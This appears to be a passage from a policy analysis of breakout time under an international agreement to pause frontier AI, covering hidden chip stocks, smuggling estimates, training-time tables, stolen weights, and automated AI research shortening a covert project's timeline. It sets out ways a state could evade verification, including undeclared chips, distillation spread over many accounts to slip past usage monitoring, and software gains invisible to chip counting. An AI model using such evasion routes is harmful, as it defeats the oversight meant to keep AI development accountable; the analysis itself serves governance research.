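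However, no one can convert a score of 44.7 percent into a breakout time in months. PostTrainBench covers only post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run. A system could do that well and still need people to choose research directions or manage a large training run. No formula comparable to the one for separative work links a benchmark score to a decisive capability.

The same results show that a test of the weights alone can understate a violator's starting point. Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent without special software around it and 44.7 percent as part of Locus, with no change to the underlying model. A model that scores below the ceiling when an agreement begins could exceed it a year later because someone has found a better way to use it. Testers can therefore establish only a minimum for what a system can do. They can also test only the models they have access to,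 which would not include one that a covert project is training on undeclared chips.

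## How far declared or hidden chips would take a violator

In an overt breakout, a state could use all its large, declared data centers. A covert project would have only the chips the state had kept out of other parties' records, so it would take much longer.

China's declared chips would far outnumber those in a covert project like the one in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them used for AI research and development. A covert Chinese project, built under a hydroelectric dam, has about 500,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9 percent of the total. The same share of the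 2029 stock would be 18 million H100-equivalents, 36 times as many as the covert project has.

### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run is the compute it needs divided by the rate at which the chips supply it:

training time = training compute / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a developer might get 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 FLOP. Half a million would take 29 days to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, had published by September 2025.

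The table extends this to other numbers of chips. Its last column is a hypothetical run a hundred times larger than that estimate.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 40 years |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 10 days | 2.6 years |
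| 20 million | 2 minutes | 17 hours | 72 days |

The shortest times, such as two minutes, only indicate scale, since nobody would organize a training run that short. Training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, could halve every entry.

With 500,000 hidden chips, a violator could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in a month, but that would only produce a model like those that already exist. To make a better one, the violator's researchers would have to find better methods, test them in many smaller runs, prepare data and recover from failed attempts, and they might have to develop several generations of models. With a hidden stock this large, research would therefore take up most of the breakout time. A limit on the size of training runs would do little to slow such a project unless it also slowed the research.

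This holds only if the decisive model does not need an enormous training run. At ten times the compute of the 2025 estimate, the final run would take 500,000 chips about ten months, still short compared with years of research. At a hundred times, the run would take about eight years, and the violator would need more chips or more efficient methods. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a small stock slows the project even when the final run is quick.

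### Breakout at declared sites

A state that broke out openly would face neither limit. Plan A says the covert project it describes would have about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading lab had before the agreement, which implies that a leading lab had about 15 million H100-equivalents. China's 18 million would be enough to work at about the pace of a leading lab before the pause. The United States could work faster still, but pooling several companies' chips would not increase speed in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

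The breakout time would then be roughly the time that unrestricted development would have taken. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement begins a year or two before 2030, when the project expects superintelligence would arrive without a deal. A state that broke out soon after signing would need about that long to reach superintelligence, plus the time to remove monitoring equipment and reconfigure its data centers. Chips arranged to serve users may lack the fast connections that large training runs need. The project says work should begin now on modifying data centers so that they can run models but not train them.

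An overt breakout would be quicker later in Plan A, because the permitted ceiling rises and the declared stock of chips keeps growing. Critics of the plan consider this its main weakness. The agreement's safety would then depend almost entirely on whether rivals could respond in time.

### A registration threshold of 16 chips

An agreement also needs a minimum number of chips below which owners don't have to declare them. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, proposed a very low threshold in its draft agreement of November 2025. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and submit it to monitoring. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. It would separately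 limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP.

At these numbers, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would have a breakout time of about five years to the training limit. That limit is far below what a decisive capability would require. Epoch's 2025 estimate is 500 times higher, and the same cluster would take 2,500 years to reach it. The threshold therefore makes breakout time very long for a company or criminal group that keeps one small cluster off the register.

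The margin is smaller for post-training. Sixteen H100s could do 10^23 FLOP in six months. The draft would let people keep using many existing AI systems, and a group that wanted a more dangerous model would probably refine one of these, since that requires much less compute than training a new one. Better training methods would also reduce the margin. If developers learned to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP model in six months instead of five years. The draft therefore restricts both chips and research on such methods.

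Many small clusters could also work together. A thousand of them, each just within the threshold, would have 16,000 H100s in total, enough to do 10^24 FLOP in under two days and 5 × 10^26 in two and a half years. Slow connections between sites would lengthen those times, but perhaps not by enough to rule this out. A state with 500,000 hidden chips could pass the training limit in 83 minutes. The five years that a single small cluster would need is therefore no protection against a state, and the agreement depends on finding the chips or stopping the research.

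### Plan A's estimate for a covert project

Plan A contains the most detailed published study of a state's covert project. It assumes that China runs the project competently and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. In this scenario, China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement takes effect, when doing so does not yet violate it.

On these assumptions, they estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quoted this interval in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post about open research questions. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project. They then combine a model of hidden sites with a model of AI progress to estimate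 how far the project would get.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A project using the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to go through an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The scenario puts the chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts undetected before 2040 at under 10 percent. Because a project could fail by being too slow or by getting caught, that figure does not show how much of the protection comes from scarce chips and how much from detection.

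The 1.5 percent and the 500,000 chips do not match. Of 200 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent is 3 million, six times the covert project's stock of 500,000, which is 0.25 percent. The 80 percent interval helps to explain the difference. For 200 million chips, it runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75 percent. Alexander's 1.5 percent is therefore just above the top of the range, and the scenario's 500,000 is in the lower half. Someone may also have confused 1.5 million with 1.5 percent.

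Alexander also applies the 98.5 percent to China's chips, which is a different claim from applying it to the world's. If China has 9 percent of the world's compute, 1.5 percent of its share is 270,000 H100-equivalents. The scenario's 500,000 would be nearly 3 percent of China's chips, and the median of 1.5 million would be about 8 percent. So an inspection that accounts for 98.5 percent of the world's chips could miss a twelfth or more of the violator's.

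### Why the number of hidden chips matters so much

The difference between 500,000 and 3 million chips greatly affects breakout time. In the follow-up post, the AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion goes six times slower with ten times less compute for research, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds at other scales, a project with a fraction f of a leading lab's compute is slower by a factor of

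(1/f)^0.78

because 10^0.78 is about 6. The table applies this to the three hidden stocks, taking 15 million H100-equivalents for a leading lab and assuming that the lab would have needed one year at full speed. The last column uses the square-root rule from Gan's model instead.

| Hidden stock | Share of 200 million | Breakout time, central estimate | With the 80 percent interval | With the square-root rule |
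|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 years | 6 to 22 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6 years | 3.5 to 8 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 3.5 years | 2.4 to 4.3 years | 2.2 years |

This calculation is much simpler than the paper's model, but it also gives well over a decade for 500,000 chips. It gives less than ten years for the 1.5 percent that Alexander mentions, because a project of that size would need ten years only if a leading lab needed almost three at full speed, which is longer than the scenario allows. The claim of more than a decade therefore seems to apply to the smaller stock of 500,000 chips. At the paper's median of 1.5 million chips, breakout would take about six years, or twelve if the leading lab needed two years instead of one.

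The shortest time in the table is over two years, longer than the one-year standard in the Iran deal. If the estimates are roughly right, a covert project would leave rivals a useful amount of time, and they would not have to find every chip. But the table counts only the delay from a lack of compute, and a violator could save time in other ways.

The agreement's start date also matters. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI systems can take over all the coding in AI research. One author thinks an earlier start would improve the outlook. The same author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after that milestone, because a violator would already have AI systems that could do much of the work.

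Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and their follow-up post says they remain substantially uncertain. They say most of their uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Gan's rule, which he chose as a modeling assumption, implies a 3.2-fold slowdown for ten times less compute, just outside their interval. Neither figure comes from measurement, because no one has observed an intelligence explosion.

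### How many chips are already missing

Smuggling into China gives some evidence of how many chips a state could keep out of other countries' records. American export controls have barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median roughly equals the compute that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

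Epoch combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first started from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, Epoch got a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese gray market by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

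The detection rate is the weakest part of the first estimate. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of smuggled compute, and allows anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling. Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch's, but the three are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk estimate builds on the think tank's, and Epoch borrowed much of its gray-market method from the same source.

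Shipping records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, around 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case.

A state can also acquire parts and assemble the chips itself. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies, so these could make up to a million chips, each somewhat slower than an H100. The purchases came to light only after Huawei had the dies.

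Many of the chips smuggled into China probably sit in ordinary commercial data centers. Companies use them openly because selling them is legal within China, so they are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government's rivals. To build a covert project, the government would have to collect the chips from many owners, any of whom might reveal the project. It could also declare the chips when the agreement began. The number of smuggled chips therefore indicates how many China could withhold, but it could probably use fewer than that in secret.

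Still, the estimates suggest that Plan A's figure of 500,000 is low. Smuggled chips were about 3 percent of world compute in 2025, twice the share that Alexander says inspectors would miss and four times the authors' median. If smuggling kept pace with the growth of the world's stock, it would bring 6 million H100-equivalents into China by 2029. If it stopped now, the 660,000 already smuggled would be 0.33 percent of the 2029 stock, close to the scenario's figure. A share as low as Plan A's therefore depends on better enforcement, or on inspectors finding most of the smuggled chips once the agreement begins.

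Locating 98.5 percent of the world's chips would also be only a small improvement on what investigators may already be able to do. If 3 percent of chips are smuggled, investigators find a quarter of those, and sales records lead to all the chips that weren't smuggled, then they can already locate nearly 98 percent. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. That makes most chips easier to account for, but the remaining 1 percent would be 2 million H100-equivalents in 2029. Breakout time depends more on the number of missing chips a violator controls than on the percentage that inspectors have found.

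### A thirtieth of what?

A covert project in Plan A is slow because it has a thirtieth of a leading lab's compute in 2029. But leading labs had much less compute a few years earlier and still made rapid progress. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have almost as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025. If states paused AI today, the thirtyfold disadvantage would mostly disappear for a project with a hidden stock of that size. So the long breakout times in the table do not apply to an agreement that begins before the world's stock of chips has grown.

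One possible reply is that progress gets harder. The labs of 2029 would need their 15 million chips because the easier improvements would already have been made, and a covert project starting from the 2029 frontier would face the same harder problems with fewer chips. This is plausible if progress continues to come mainly from larger experiments and models, but it would be wrong if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI.

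A reader of the follow-up post raised this possibility with a rough comparison. On one common estimate, a human brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second, similar to an H100. A stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then have the raw computing capacity of over a million brains. No one knows how to turn that capacity into a million researchers, and estimates for the brain vary by orders of magnitude. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that hardware alone would hold back a covert project for a decade, since the project is limited by its researchers not yet knowing a better method.

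Hidden chips may also wear out. One commenter on the scenario believed, without giving data, that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project with 500,000 chips and a 14-year breakout time would have to replace its stock at least twice, which would slow it further, and each purchase would be another chance for someone to notice. A project with 3 million chips might finish before it needed any replacements.

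### Methods from lawful research

Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so a covert project could use every lawful advance on its hidden chips. Plan A accepts this because, as one author puts it, "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". It therefore slows algorithmic progress and lets lawful developers advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy.

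Critics doubt that regulators could slow progress in methods enough. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a harmless-looking training dataset. By the time American regulators realize that the dataset has made the model smarter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied it, and no government wants a diplomatic crisis over one small improvement. The commenter's estimate that such regulation would slow progress by at most a factor of two is only a guess, but the example is realistic about how officials might behave. Each small advance would be hard to oppose, and a covert project would benefit from all of them.

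Halting lawful research would deprive a covert project of this help, but it would also make the project's own progress a greater advantage. One author considered a halt in which governments dismantle the chip industry and someone hides 100,000 chips. He suggested that by 2040 the project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research. A 100-fold gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed to train a given model from 5 × 10^28 FLOP to 5 × 10^26, and 100,000 chips could train it in 145 days instead of 40 years. He thought the same project would gain much less advantage under Plan A, where lawful AI would have advanced too.

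The critic replied that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would probably not attempt a covert project, and that espionage would more likely than not expose one. In a world with few chips and robots, even a successful violator would have to build up its industry before it could use its AI to dominate others, and rivals would see the buildup. So whether the covert project's model is decisive depends on how many chips and robots exist when the model is ready.

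### Stolen weights and open models

Stealing a model could save a violator more time than any published method. If a covert project stole the weights of one of the expert-level models that Plan A eventually permits, it would reach the endpoint used in Plan A's under-10-percent estimate without training anything, and could skip years of research. It would still need chips to run the model, and 500,000 H100-equivalents would limit how many copies it could run at once.

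The plan tries to prevent this by keeping the most capable models in guarded data centers. According to Astral Codex Ten, their outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives. Data centers are far from that standard now. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a 2025 report warning that existing weaknesses could doom a secret American superintelligence project from the start. In the scenario, the companies become confident in their defenses quickly enough to resume scaling in January 2030. According to the plan, the date is not essential, but the parties must eventually be able to agree on whether theft is possible.

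A violator could also train its own model on a permitted model's answers, a technique called distillation, without stealing the permitted model. The plan calls for better ways to limit how much capability a violator could gain this way. It would monitor how people use the most capable models, which should expose anyone who collects answers on a large scale or uses the models for secret AI research. A patient violator could spread its requests over many accounts, so monitoring would probably slow distillation more than stop it.

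Open-weight models already give every violator a good starting point. Estimates for 2026 put the best of them about four months behind the best closed models. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep it, even if an agreement later prohibits it. If states froze AI at the current frontier, a violator without closed weights would start at most about four months of development behind the most capable permitted models. Destroying the most advanced closed models would therefore set a violator back from a decisive capability by no more than about four months.

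At the fourteenfold slowdown in the table for 500,000 chips, a small covert project would need nearly five years to do four months of a leading lab's work. That estimate is probably too high, because the violator would know that the destroyed models could be built and would have read much of the research behind them. Still, a violator with few chips could need a year or more to redo even a few months of lost progress, which is some reason for an agreement to require deleting advanced weights and to stop new open-weight releases near the ceiling.

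## How automated AI research could shorten breakout time

The estimates for hidden chips assume that a shortage of compute would keep slowing a violator down. A violator could partly offset the shortage by using AI systems to search for methods that need less compute. It could run this search on chips it already has, using its best model.

### More research from the same chips

Suppose a violator has 100,000 chips and a model that can do the work of an AI researcher, and each copy of the model needs ten chips to run. Half the chips can run 5,000 copies around the clock, and the other half can run their experiments. If the copies find a method that does the same work with half the compute, the same chips can run 10,000 copies. If the method also halves the compute needed for training, they can test twice as many ideas. The next improvement should then come sooner. Eventually the violator uses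 the new methods to train a better model and replaces the old one, so its automated researchers become more skilled as well as more numerous.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines the extreme version of this process. Software here means everything in AI development except the hardware, including training methods, data and the programs built around a model. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do every task in AI research, its owner could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If each round of improvement then came faster than the last, these automated researchers could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, even without new chips.

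Most proposals for governing AI track chips or set thresholds for training compute. A violator that advances through software doesn't need to buy chips, build anything or use more electricity, so its progress might not show up in either measure. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post about AI companies, adds that most of the data centers would already exist before the acceleration began. Its author expects that data centers serving weak models to customers would look very similar to those running powerful AI researchers. Eth and Davidson conclude that monitors would have to follow a developer's research and test the models it uses internally. Counting chips would still be useful, because rivals would learn how much hardware the violator's researchers have to share.

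### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Better researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas become harder to find. For example, developers can benefit only once from removing duplicated text from their training data or correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of data. Progress speeds up only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires.

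Economists often describe this with an equation from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, taken for now to mean algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. R is research effort, and δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

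Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed human staff, R stays the same and growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and what happens depends on the ratio

r = λ / β

This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises over time. If r is 1, the rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but at a slowing percentage rate. With no duplication of work, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the one before if r = 2, and about 20 percent more if r = 0.8.

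Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing growth in software efficiency in several areas of computing with growth in the number of researchers. Their range is 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli's survey of such estimates, so they concluded that AI research would probably accelerate once AI did all of it. A later Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), used a central value of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The other central estimates in the survey run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The estimates therefore favour acceleration but are too imprecise to rule out fading.

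Software also cannot improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of that limit on interviews about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a reply to a reader, one of them called such estimates especially speculative and accepted that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely in their simulations. The limit seems less important for breakout time, because a violator may need only a modest part of the possible gains.

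Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort with a single number, because that implies that enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. On that view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Research accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If AI becomes efficient but cannot do some essential tasks, the people doing those tasks limit the pace of research. A violator whose AI can do more tasks, but no more efficiently, only divides the same chips among more tasks.

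His central estimate of returns is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Both did in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, and its growth rate was the largest source of uncertainty. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. A stolen or permitted model can give a covert project capability at once, but the project would still have to improve efficiency to get more work from its few chips.

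### Closing a hundredfold gap

Suppose a decisive model would take 100 times as much compute as a covert project can spend. An example is the eight-year training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 500,000 H100-equivalents, which a hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut to 29 days. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the project would have to wait

ln 100 / ln g years

for them to close the gap.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates of g. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. Pretraining is the main training run on large amounts of text. For a developer's methods as a whole, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 3.5 times a year, and Ho (2026) estimated 10 times. Gundlach and colleagues (2025)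 argued that the gain in pretraining depends on scale, from about 1.5 times a year for small models to 2.5 times for the largest.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 11.4 years |
| 2.5x | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 5.0 years |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 3.5x | Whitfill and colleagues | 3.7 years |
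| 10x | Ho | 2.0 years |

Automated researchers could shorten these times. If they made efficiency double 1.6 times as often as it does when growing 3x a year, efficiency would grow 6x a year and the gap would close in 2.6 years. If they made it double 3.7 times as often, efficiency would grow 60x a year and the gap would close in 1.1 years. Both rates are illustrations, not measurements of what automated researchers can do.

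Some measures show much faster AI progress than those in the table, but they would be misleading here. The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Tadepalli attributes part of this fall to better hardware, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. On one test of graduate-level science questions, better methods alone lowered the price by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

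A hundredfold gain is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. But the whole field made that progress, with far more chips and people than a covert project would have. Its resources were also growing, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff and experimental compute each grew about threefold a year. A project with a fixed staff and stock of chips would be unlikely to sustain a rate of progress that depended on such growth.

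The next table gives rough estimates, from the growth equation, of the time needed for a hundredfold gain if a project starts at 3x a year and its researchers do not duplicate work. In one column a fixed number of people do all the research, and in the other AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips.

| Returns to research effort | Fixed human staff | AI researchers on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
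| 0.8 | 230 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 90 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.2 | 50 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 16 years | 1.6 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 1.2 years |

The figures for a human staff are probably too long, because people in a covert project would use AI for part of their work and could copy methods others published. Still, the difference between the columns is large at every level of returns. With returns of 0.8, progress slows over time and there is no intelligence explosion, but AI researchers would still close the gap in about eight years, compared with more than two centuries for people. A violator needs only enough progress to reach the decisive capability, so breakout could be fast even if an explosion is impossible.

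The starting pace matters as much as the returns. A project that began at a tenth of the field's pace would take ten times as long in every row, so 2.9 years would become 29. Automated researchers would give the project enough labor, so its starting pace would depend mainly on how much a lack of chips for experiments slowed it.

### Whether experiments hold researchers back

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a project has a thousand times as many researchers but can run only the same number of experiments, most of the researchers might end up waiting for results.

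Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let E be compute for experiments and L the amount of research labor, each set to 1 at the start. If both matter equally at first, research output is

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

If L rises a thousandfold and E stays the same, output rises about 330-fold at σ = 2.58. At σ = 0.5 output doubles, and as σ approaches zero the increase approaches zero.

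*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on AI companies to make two estimates of σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute in AI research. The estimate that counted all research compute implied that labor could easily replace it. The estimate that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models was about zero. The results therefore support either an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware or a rapid stall, depending on whether useful experiments have to be as large as frontier models. Whitfill and Wu say that their data on compute and wages are limited, and neither estimate seems strong enough to settle the question.

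Eth and Davidson reply that better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Image recognition systems in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power to run that equally capable systems needed in 2012. If experiments become more efficient in the same way, a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year. To the objection that each new generation takes months to train, they similarly reply that greater efficiency also shortens training.

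This reply is weaker if each new generation needs larger experiments, which would use up the savings. But the largest experiments have grown because companies keep training larger models, which a covert project with a fixed supply of chips cannot do. It would try to reach a known level of capability with a training run small enough for its hardware, so its experiments might not need to grow.

However, methods that work on a small scale may not deliver the same gains. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations to see where past progress had come from. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6. At that rate, changes that don't depend on scale would take about half a century to produce a hundredfold gain.

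Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have had little reason to look for methods that suited small training runs because they were rapidly acquiring more compute. That would weaken this objection, since a project that could not get more compute would have every reason to look for such methods, and AI researchers might find them. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that enough of these methods exist. Better judgment about which experiments to run could also save compute. Tadepalli notes that research judgment beyond the best human level is prominent in other forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but his own model treats it only as a gain in efficiency and omits compute for experiments.

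The dispute matters more for covert projects than for overt breakouts. A covert project has to divide a small stock of chips between running automated researchers and testing their ideas, so if a lack of compute for experiments limits progress, it would reach that limit early. A state that used all its declared data centers could have about as much compute as a leading lab, and automated researchers would let it use that compute without first hiring thousands of experts. Automation is therefore more certain to shorten an overt breakout. It might save a covert project only a little time, or it might remove most of the years of delay that a shortage of chips seems to guarantee.

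### How much AI research AI did by autumn 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. Without more staff or chips, acceleration can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

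They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half, and each further doubling would take longer.

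Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true value even lower. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, research would already have met the threshold over those points. The calculation also covers people working with AI, whereas Forethought considers what would happen once AI does all the research. So the feedback could be too weak in 2026 and still become strong enough once AI can do the remaining tasks.

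AI companies report rapid growth in how much AI research their systems do. Anthropic publishes an index that, as Tadepalli describes it, divides the company's work on models into 378 types of task, weights each by staff time and rates how far AI has automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders cannot check the result. The company has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Research may still depend on the tasks that Claude does not lead.

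In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people decide what to work on. This was the company's own assessment, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds the systems worth a lot of compute, but outsiders cannot tell from this how much faster its research goes.

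Tests of whole research projects have given mixed results. In an Anthropic experiment described by IFP, AI systems improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent. The AI systems and the researchers each had five to seven days. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI systems the questions behind two unpublished papers. The systems did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that a violator could already automate much of the engineering and would still need experts to judge whether the research was good.

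Adding more AI researchers also seems to help less than the simplest growth model implies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much AI systems could speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Contributors to a public contest on the same task estimated that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI systems found cheap improvements at first but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run on one narrow task. If it holds more widely, a violator could not make up for its systems' weaknesses just by running more copies of them.

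It is also unclear whether AI's growing role has made AI progress faster overall. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models began a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Even if the trend is steady, automation could be having an effect by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. That would help a covert project, which could not compensate by hiring more people and buying more chips.

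These measurements could be out of date by the time an agreement begins. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and that a simple METR forecast predicts AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Company leaders have an interest in optimistic forecasts, and METR's forecast extrapolates from recent trends. But if development continued until 2032, even the later forecast would put this level of automation within the likely life of an agreement signed in the next few years.

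### What this means for the ceiling

A higher ceiling gives a violator better research tools as well as a shorter distance to cover. Tadepalli roughly estimates how much better the tools get, using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do.

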